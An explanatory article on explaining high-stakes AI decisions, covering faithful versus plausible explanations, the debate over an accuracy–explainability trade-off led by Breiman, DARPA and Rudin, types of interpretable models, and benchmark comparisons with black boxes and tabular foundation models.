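# Explaining High-Stakes AI Decisions: Accuracy, Explainability and Misleading Explanations

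## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and who needs one?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, in terms a person can follow, of how a system got from a particular set of inputs to a particular output. Doctors, lenders, judges and soldiers now take advice from AI systems, and the people who act on that advice or are affected by it often ask for an explanation. Computer scientists who work on explainable AI (XAI) try to provide one. They disagree about the accuracy–explainability trade-off, the claim that making a model easier to explain makes it less accurate, which some researchers reject outright. They also disagree about how far to trust the explanations, since an explanation can be convincing but wrong about how the system reached its output.

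Suppose a hospital runs every chest X-ray through a program that scores it between 0 and 1 for signs of a lung tumour. The program gives 0.8 to the X-ray of a woman who came in with a cough, and her X-ray moves to the top of the radiologist's list. This is a decision-support system, meaning that software recommends and a person formally decides. The radiologist wants to know whether the program is right this time. The patient asks why it picked her out. The hospital's managers care more about the next ten thousand X-rays, and whether the program will fail on the kind of patients they treat. A regulator asks what tests the developer ran. If the radiologist overrules the program and the patient turns out to have a tumour, a court may ask what the radiologist knew and whether that was a good reason to overrule the program.

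### Who asks, and for what

Radiologists put accuracy first. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 of them at two hospitals in the Netherlands and Switzerland, all with some experience of AI. Seventeen named accuracy and reliability as key to their trust. Nine mentioned transparency, meaning who built a program, how it was built, how it reaches its conclusions and what might make it malfunction. Most did not want the full technical detail. Many compared the understanding they wanted to their working knowledge of MRI physics, which is enough for them to notice when something has gone wrong with a scanner.

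Patients split more sharply. *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) found two camps of roughly equal size in seven German focus groups with 34 patients. One camp would accept an unexplained diagnosis if someone had proved the system's superior performance. As one participant said, "I don't care, as long as it works". The other wanted a process that someone could reconstruct to clear up misdiagnoses and assign responsibility. The participants were well educated and comfortable with technology, so other patients may divide differently. Patients agree more about what doctors should explain. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* surveyed 222 people, and 201 thought that a physician who disagrees with the AI should explain why. They wanted the doctor's reasons, which an explanation of the program cannot provide.

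Outside medicine, the questions people ask depend on their role. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, grouped people by their role around a system: those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its advice, those whom the decision affects and those who examine it afterwards. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a lower risk score. A military commander wants to be sure that an order to engage is a good one, and a later tribunal wants to scrutinise that order. Some of these interests conflict. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it, and an enemy would want to know how to avoid recognition. Affected people also want contestability, the ability to show grounds for overturning a decision. Job titles are only a rough guide to what explanation someone wants. An auditor with no training in machine learning,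 for example, may still want the case-by-case detail that a developer uses for debugging (*Beyond Expertise and Roles*, 2021).

Officials and courts add their own requirements. IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on transparency that *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes, separates end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Certifiers need to know what steps someone took to verify and validate the system, which is a different thing from the reasons behind any single output. For disputes over single decisions, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, hold that an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

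- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

For the woman with the cough, these questions become what on the film raised the score, whether the score would have stayed low without the shadow near her collarbone, and why the man before her, with much the same shadow, got 0.2. Feature attributions address the first question by giving each input a number for its share in the output. Counterfactual explanations address the second by stating what would have had to differ for the output to change.

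Explanations also take time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly graduated doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues while experienced ones do not, because as doctors gain experience, they become less likely to make mistakes and their time becomes more valuable. They say society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decider, when there is something to gain from finding a mistake, and when there is some reason to suspect one. Legal duties to explain, such as those in lending, build on similar considerations.

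### Black boxes and where their opacity comes from

The X-ray program advises on a high-stakes decision, meaning one where an error can cause someone to lose their health, liberty, livelihood or life. Machine learning developed around tasks with much less at risk, such as recognising handwriting or placing online advertisements. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that in high-stakes work, even one false positive or false negative could be too many.

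A black box is a model that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how it reaches each output. A hypothetical scorecard might give two points for a smoking history, two for a shadow wider than a centimetre and one for age over 60, and recommend a scan at three points or more. Anyone could add up a patient's points, see which items produced the total and argue about whether smoking deserves two points. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of interpretable models, doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes interpretable models as those whose form is constrained to make them useful to someone or consistent with knowledge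 of the domain. For data in tables, that often means using few variables, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

If the model is a black box, people can still ask for a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin describes the most common form as a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. The hospital in the example therefore has to trust both the program and the method that explains it.

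People fail to understand a system for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. In the case of secrecy, the owner withholds an explanation that may be easy to give. For example, US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and a company owns the formula, which takes in more than 130 factors. Disclosure would solve the problem of secrecy, but it would do little for a patient who cannot read code and needs training or an expert to interpret it. And when a neural network combines millions of numbers, the developer can publish all of them and experts can still be unable to say why one X-ray scored 0.8.

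These causes can also combine. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes military AI as often both secret and complex. States keep their systems secret for national security, and many of those systems use neural networks whose outputs their own operators cannot trace. After-the-fact explanation methods address the complexity, but they don't oblige a company or an army to disclose its records.

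### Faithful, plausible and comprehensible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers in language processing often failed to distinguish the two, and argued for testing them separately. An explanation is comprehensible if its reader can understand its content, but a radiologist can understand an explanation and still think it absurd. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, give the example of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weights describe the model completely, yet they may mean nothing to a layperson. Rizzo and colleagues therefore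 prefer to speak of degrees of explainability, with no clear line between interpretable models and black boxes.

The flagged X-ray shows the combinations most clearly. Suppose the score of 0.8 came from either a dense spot in the upper lung or a small metal marker that technicians on the intensive-care ward leave in the corner of their films. An after-the-fact explanation method then outlines part of the image.

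| | The radiologist finds it plausible | The radiologist finds it implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The spot produced the score, and the outline surrounds the spot. | The marker produced the score, and the outline surrounds the marker. |
| Unfaithful | The marker produced the score, but the outline surrounds the spot. | The spot produced the score, but the outline surrounds blank film beside the shoulder. |

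An outline around the marker will look ridiculous to a radiologist, but it helps by revealing a fault in the program. An outline around blank film also arouses suspicion, though it may lead the radiologist to reject a good finding because of a bad explanation. When the outline is around the spot but the score comes from the marker, nothing looks wrong. The radiologist concludes that the program recognises tumours and may trust it on the next film, which has a marker but no tumour. This is a misleading explanation, meaning one that gives its reader a false belief about how the model works or how far to trust it. It encourages overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

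Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, even by reading it carefully, because if they understood the model they would not need an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Rudin shows how such an explanation could arise. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that imitates it might produce the rule that a person is likely to be arrested because he is black. The rule could closely match the original model's predictions but would misdescribe how it makes them, because the original does not use race directly.

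Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. They hold interpretable models to the same standard, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified.

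Even a faithful explanation can mislead. The follow-up paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describes a system that judges whether a review is favourable. One component, the selector, picks out some words, and another, the predictor, gives a verdict from those words alone. Highlighting the chosen words looks like a faithful explanation, since nothing else reached the predictor. But the selector may already have determined the verdict and encoded it in its choice, for example by picking words near the beginning for a good review and near the end for a bad one, or commas for one and full stops for the other. Readers assume that the meaning of the words mattered, because people highlight words for their meaning. In that case they misunderstand how the system reached its verdict, even though the highlights accurately show what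 the predictor received.

A faithful explanation shows how the program reached its answer, not whether the answer is right. If the dense spot is an old scar, an outline around it correctly shows what raised the score, even though the patient has no tumour. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the nicer-looking highlights, though every highlight would misrepresent how the model works. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, ask researchers to provide separate evidence for predictive performance, faithfulness, comprehension and benefit to patients.

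### What an accuracy figure means

Accuracy, in its simplest sense, is the share of cases a model gets right. The same accuracy can result from very different errors. Suppose a program scores ten X-rays, two with tumours and eight without. It gives the tumours 0.8 and 0.4, and the healthy X-rays 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the hospital flags everything above 0.55, the program catches one tumour, misses the other and raises one false alarm, so its accuracy is 80%. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches both tumours and raises two false alarms, and its accuracy is still 80%. A program that never flagged anyone would miss both tumours and also be 80% accurate.

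Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a tumour film and a healthy film. The tumour film that scored 0.8 ranks above all eight healthy films and the one that scored 0.4 ranks above six, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A program that gave every film the same score would get 0.5, because ties count as half.

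AUC doesn't measure whether scores are accurate estimates of risk. If every score in the example were halved, the AUC would still be 0.875, even though each score would then imply half the risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends reporting AUC alongside calibration (whether about 80% of the films with a score of 0.8 really show tumours) and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs missed cases against false alarms. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori* notes that AUC can also mislead when one outcome is very rare. If ten people in 10,000 have a tumour, a program that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false alarms.

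Such figures hold only for cases like those in the test. Suppose a developer tests the program on 9,000 films from younger adults and 1,000 from people over 75, and it gets 8,700 and 700 of them right. The developer can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy. In a hospital where four patients in five are over 75, the same program would be right about 75% of the time, even if nothing else differed. This is why half of the radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which patients a system had learned from. It is also why the US FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles drawn up with Canadian and British regulators, encourages makers to disclose which patient groups their data represent poorly, when inputs will not match the data used to develop the device, and how a hospital can run its own acceptance tests on site.

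A program that relied on the metal marker could score very well on test films from the hospital that supplied its training films, because the marker would go with serious illness in both sets. Its accuracy would collapse at a hospital whose technicians use no markers. Testing at that second hospital would expose the fault, and so would a faithful explanation of the program's decision on a single film, provided someone looked at the explanation and did not explain away the marker's role.

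## Why would a more accurate model be harder to explain?

The hospital could sort its patients with a scorecard, and the radiologist could check every total by hand. It uses an opaque program instead because its managers expect the program to find more tumours. The reasoning behind that expectation has four steps:

1. Outcomes often depend on complicated patterns. The chance that a shadow on the lung is cancer might rise quickly with its width and then level off, and it might rise faster in smokers.
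2. Flexible models can capture more of these patterns. A simple linear model adds the same amount of risk for every extra millimetre, whether or not the patient smokes, while a neural network can learn a different curve for each group.
3. Flexible models owe this freedom to a large number of interacting parts, more than a person can follow.
4. Anyone who wants the extra accuracy therefore has to give up some explainability.

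Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define the trade-off as existing if, for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. This claim covers only some tasks, so finding one where a scorecard matches a neural network doesn't refute it. Nor does finding a task where the best model so far is opaque prove it, because someone may still find a simple model that performs as well.

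### Breiman's forests and DARPA's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman gave an influential early version of the argument in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which described two cultures among people who fit models to data. One culture, which by his estimate included 98% of statisticians, assumes a formula for how nature produced the data and then estimates the numbers in it. The other, to which Breiman belonged, treats that process as unknown and looks for whatever algorithm predicts best.

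Breiman's evidence came from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes/no questions. Trees are easy to read. When he showed Colorado judges a tree showing what delayed criminal trials, one of its questions singled out District N, and he overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But a random forest, which builds perhaps 100 trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes, made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets he tried. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called the conflict between the two the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better, and advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model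 afterwards.

Fifteen years later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, built a programme around the same idea. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning (large neural networks) often the most accurate and decision trees among the most explainable. The day after the call, the programme's manager charted this tension for prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), with accuracy on one axis, explainability on the other, and families of models placed between them.

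The chart was not based on data. Its explainability scale is labeled "notional", its axes have no units, and Gunning cited no experiment. Rudin, who credits the chart to the call for proposals, objects that it looks like the result of running several algorithms on one data set, which nobody had done. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. But Gunning was using the chart to set a goal. He wanted new methods that would be more explainable and still accurate. DARPA listed rule-based models that Rudin had helped to develop among the promising directions, though it expected such models to perform somewhat worse.

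### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She draws partly on her work, begun in 2007, on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from records going back to the 1880s. She reports that on a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by showing readable models to the power engineers, whose comments exposed errors in the data. A black box could also learn from corrected data, but the most accurate models the team found were sparse, meaning they used few variables.

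The other part is mathematical, and it starts from an observation in Breiman's own paper. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If an analyst wants to predict something from five of 30 available variables, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and Breiman found that many of them usually come within 1% of the best. The Rashomon set collects all such models:

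Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here F is the class of models, such as all decision trees with up to ten levels. L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate. If the best tree is wrong on 15% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong on 16% or fewer.

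A margin of that size is often smaller than the uncertainty in the test. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past loans and it gets 850 right, an accuracy of 85%. The standard error, which measures how much that accuracy typically varies between samples, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. If a second model scores 84% on a different 1,000 loans, the lender cannot tell which is better. Testing both models on the same loans can help, depending on how often they disagree. If they disagree on 100 loans and the first model is right on 55 of them, its lead of ten loans could easily be luck. The same lead is less likely to be luck if they disagree on only 20 loans and the first model is right on 15.

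If a lender can't measure a difference in accuracy between the two models, choosing the readable one causes no measurable loss of accuracy. But a small difference may still exist, and one percentage point means 10,000 more mistakes per million applicants. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point would take about 20,000 test cases.

In an April 2026 keynote, Rudin attributed the existence of so many good models to noise, according to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report by INFORMS, a professional society for analytics. Noise here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. If 100 loan applicants have identical files and 85 of them will repay, a model that uses only the files has to treat them all alike. It can be right about at most 85 of them, and a one-line rule that predicts repayment for everyone already achieves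 that. If the files differ in trivial details, a flexible model can seem to do better by memorising which past applicants defaulted, but those details won't help it with new applicants.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes measured errors more variable, so complex models do worse on new cases than on the data they learned from. Analysts who see this move to simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models score close to the best. Simple models can also closely approximate many complex ones, so if a large and varied set of complex models does well, some simple model probably does well too.

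The argument applies to loans, reoffending and many medical outcomes. It is much weaker for tasks with little noise, such as recognising objects in photographs, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks.

Breiman's results partly fit this account. The forest beat the tree by nine percentage points in recognizing letters of the alphabet, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but by only 1.1 points on a diabetes data set, where even the forest was wrong about 24% of the time. On a data set about types of glass, however, the forest was wrong 22% of the time and still beat the tree by more than eight points, so a high error rate doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be nearly as accurate. Rudin explains such gaps by arguing that Breiman tested trees from one algorithm, CART, and blamed decision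 trees in general for CART's weaknesses.

### When is there a simple model to find?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved that accurate simple models exist under certain conditions. Their main theorem compares a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it, and requires that:

- the Rashomon set of the complex class is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models
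- every model in that set has a simpler model close to it, meaning one whose predictions differ by no more than a fixed amount
- a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its measured error.

If all this holds, each separate neighbourhood that fits inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. A larger set is therefore more likely to contain one. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A random sample of 526 models then has a better than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs about 5,000 models for a similar chance. Semenova and colleagues admit that this comparison with random sampling is artificial, because simple models aren't a random sample. They could all lie in a region where none is accurate, which is why the theorem needs its second condition.

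Meeting that condition can require a very large model. For example, a model might divide the possible inputs into a grid of boxes and make one prediction per box, as a very large decision tree could. According to a standard result that Semenova and colleagues cite, the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of boxes and d is the number of variables. Halving that limit takes 2^d times as many boxes, or 1,024 times as many with ten variables. A model can therefore have a simple form and still be much too big to read.

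Analysts usually can't check these conditions in advance. Semenova and colleagues say most are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice, and the Rashomon set that matters most, the one for future cases, can't be measured. As an indirect check, they suggest comparing several very different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a readable model. They also examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees or polynomials of increasing size. In every one, the error on the training data fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. This suggests that added complexity soon stops helping, at least for those two kinds of model. They did not run the same analysis on neural networks.

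Even if a good simple model exists, finding the best one can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. The theory gives analysts a reason to try interpretable models first, especially on noisy data, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find a good one. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but this reflects her experience with particular applications. One of her policy proposals suits this uncertainty, since it would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

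### How to build an interpretable model

Rudin describes many of these models as solutions to one problem, which is to find the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

Size might mean the number of rules or the number of variables. The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for complexity. If size is the number of rules and λ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

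A **scoring system** adds up whole-number points, like the scorecard for lung scans. Doctors have made hundreds of these by hand, but an algorithm can choose both the items and the points. Rudin gives a five-item example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point, for instance, and being 40 or over subtracts one. Totals run from −1 (an 11.9% risk) to 4 (a 95.3% risk). Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers tends to reduce accuracy, so the algorithm has to search among the whole numbers directly. With 20 variables and points from −10 to 10, there are 21^20 possible systems, or about 3 × 10^26. Specialised methods can still find the best system, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of variables.

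A **sparse decision tree** asks only a few questions. Older algorithms such as CART choose one question at a time, always taking the one that helps most at that moment. This can go wrong. Suppose a drug harms people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and half of all people have each variant, independently of the other. Asking about either variant alone is no help, so the algorithm may pass over both, though a tree that asked about both would be right every time. Rudin says that such algorithms may use 200 conditions when five would do. Newer ones search for the best tree as a whole. A close relative of the tree is the rule list, which is a chain of if-then statements. One algorithm took less than a minute to find this list for predicting arrest within two years from Florida data:

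- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A **generalized additive model** (GAM) gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fi(xi)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes/no question is the probability of a yes. Each xi is an input, such as age, and fi is the curve that turns it into a contribution. β0 is the starting value. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. Suppose a lender's model starts at −2, and an applicant's age adds 0.5 and her debts add 1. The total, −0.5, corresponds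 to a 38% chance of default. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. Rudin says she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model where a straight line for age is appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which a GAM can represent. But a GAM needs extra terms for pairs of variables to make a wide shadow count for more in a smoker.

All of these models become unreadable if they grow large enough, and nobody has set an agreed limit. Rudin's figure of seven things in mind, give or take two, and her rule of thumb that a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper suggest these rough limits:

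| Type of model | What the reader does | Where it becomes hard to read as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | Adds up points | Above about nine items |
| Decision tree | Answers questions along one path | Above about three levels, which can already give eight end points; ten levels can give 1,024 |
| GAM | Reads one value from each curve and adds them | Above about nine curves, or fewer if there are terms for pairs |

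Someone who only needs to understand one decision can still follow a larger model. In a ten-level decision tree, each decision depends on at most ten questions, but the tree has too many paths for anyone to check them all for mistakes.

### Different readers, tasks and purposes

People can misread even a small model. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested two interpretable and two black-box models on users. Some models predicted which Portuguese students were at risk of failing, and others estimated house prices in King County, Washington. Users tried to predict a model's output and name its most important input. There was no statistically significant difference between interpretable and black-box models, and the highest scores on both tasks came from users of black boxes. When users saw a tree diagram, many picked the question at the top as the most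 important input even when it wasn't.

These results challenge the third step of the argument for the trade-off, the claim that people can't follow flexible models, but only if "follow" means predicting and understanding what a model does. Bell and colleagues measured this, and they note that someone may manage it without knowing how the model works. A defendant who wants to check whether a clerk entered the wrong number of prior offences, and whether the mistake changed the result, needs to see the calculation. The accuracy results also depended on the measure. The two kinds of model had about the same overall accuracy, and the black boxes did better only on a measure suited to tight budgets, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranked highest. A school that can afford tutors for only a quarter of its students might therefore face a trade-off that a school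 with more money does not.

Crook and colleagues argue that more accurate models are harder to explain when the task is complex. Black boxes may find hidden patterns, which are combinations of inputs that predict the outcome but that nobody can state simply. Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find it as well. Crook and colleagues think this is unlikely, given the history of image and language processing. For decades researchers designed features by hand for simpler models, and the results were poor until neural networks learned their own features from raw pixels and text. Nobody has managed to write down a good rule for recognising a face, for example, even though almost everyone can do it.

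Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. The user can see which parts matched but not why the network found them similar, because the layers that judge similarity still belong to an ordinary neural network.

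Crook and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability depends on the domain, the risks and the available resources. A small clinic may lack the experts to find a good simple model even if one exists. Rudin agrees that the search takes skill and computing time, but argues that in high-stakes decisions avoiding a flawed model is worth that effort.

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that accuracy and explainability don't truly trade off once developers specify where and why they will use a model. A true trade-off, they say, needs two goals that nobody can fully achieve together, and a hard choice in which each option is better in some respect. Once the purpose is specified, either some model achieves both goals or one option is clearly better on grounds of knowledge alone, without any appeal to moral values. If a lender's scorecard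 is as accurate as its neural network, for instance, the first requirement fails and there is no trade-off. The X-ray program is a harder case. If its only purpose is to put urgent films at the top of a list, the hospital may just want the best ranking. If it must also give patients grounds to contest a diagnosis, an opaque program with a slightly better ranking may no longer be the right choice. Deciding which of these purposes the program should serve is partly a moral question, so moral values still affect the choice of model through the choice of purpose.

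## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

For data in tables, such as patient records and loan files, the best interpretable models come within about two percentage points, on average, of black boxes built from hundreds of decision trees. A newer kind of neural network outperforms interpretable models by a wider margin, at least on small data sets. For photographs and free text, no fully interpretable model competes with black boxes. The measured gap also depends on which interpretable model researchers test, and in many studies it is a weak one.

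### Comparisons on tabular data

Statisticians noticed long ago that simple models do well on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap could still matter a great deal in a hospital, so later researchers have tried to measure it more carefully.

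Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven versions of the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per variable, with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 data sets. They tried many settings for every model, 68,500 runs in all, which makes the comparison fairer because a researcher who tunes only one model can easily make it look like the best. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. That rules out the claim that black boxes always perform better, but it doesn't tell a lender whether one would perform better on its own loan files. Twenty data sets is also a small sample, and they first posted their results in September 2024, before the strongest of the newer neural networks came out.

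*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a business-school article for managers from INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study of nearly 100 data sets by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues. It reports that a readable model could replace a black box without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of them. In the study itself, however, the best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of the 90 data sets, usually by a small margin but in a few cases by a very large one. The article may be counting small losses as no loss, but the two percentages are so close that someone may have reversed the result.

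The study's design also put readable models at a disadvantage. It limited them to seven nodes, rules or coefficients and left out GAMs. For each data set, the researchers picked the best black box and the best readable model by their scores on the test data. They had more black boxes to choose from, so a black box had more chances to score well by luck. But they also left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest black boxes for tabular data. The accuracy gap tended to be larger where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second finding fits Rudin's argument that noise favours simple models.

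Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Nine methods were for regression, which means predicting a number such as a house price, and seven were for classification, which here meant predicting one of two outcomes. The results show how much the choice of interpretable model matters, but not what a black box would add, because the study compared interpretable models only with one another.

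In regression, the methods had a clear ranking. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of variables, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did almost as well, while ordinary linear models came near the bottom. Billa and colleagues could often predict which of two methods would do better from properties of the data, such as how far the relationship was from a straight line. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods overlapped too much to rank, and the properties of the data didn't help predict which method would do better. Loan defaults and diagnoses are classification problems, so an analyst who works on them has to try several readable models and compare the results.

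The team also tested the models on changed data. For regression, they held back a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the most expensive houses, for testing. The ranking stayed mostly the same, although decision trees and polynomial formulas fell. LASSO, a linear method that drops variables of little use, held up better. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the rankings still overlapped. These are artificial changes to how often each outcome occurs, whereas a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere may also have different scanners and record-keeping habits.

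Making a model readable can also take more computing time. Algorithms that search for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method with nearly the same accuracy, but took up to about 100 times longer to train.

### Have newer black boxes widened the gap?

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. A lender gives the model its past loans and their outcomes, along with a new application, and the model makes a prediction without further training. The best-known families are TabPFN and TabICL.

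Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested one of these models, TabICLv2, on four collections of data sets. They also tested CatBoost, a black box that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Collection (number of data sets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
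|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The EBM was at most 2.0 points behind CatBoost, and slightly ahead on one collection. It was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. Logistic regression, a linear model and the only interpretable one in many studies, was 5.9 to 10.8 points behind. A study that compared only logistic regression with TabICLv2 would therefore report a gap about 1.8 to 4.9 times as large as a study that used the EBM, depending on the collection.

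Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows per data set. This limit probably helps the foundation models, since training in advance should matter most when new data are scarce. A bank with a million past loans could see a smaller difference.

The foundation models also did better on average in other 2026 results. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.854 for TabPFN on 49 data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, which builds trees much as CatBoost does. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark, TabArena, on which a later version of TabPFN substantially outperformed carefully tuned tree models.

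Results on medical data are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabICL beat XGBoost on a diabetes data set (0.845 against 0.828) and a heart data set (0.904 against 0.885), but scored about two points lower than XGBoost on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC and eICU. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on 88,413 survey respondents. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for everyone, and TabICL took about 19 minutes. Target leakage happens when the inputs include something that reveals the answer, which can raise a model's score far more than a better algorithm would.

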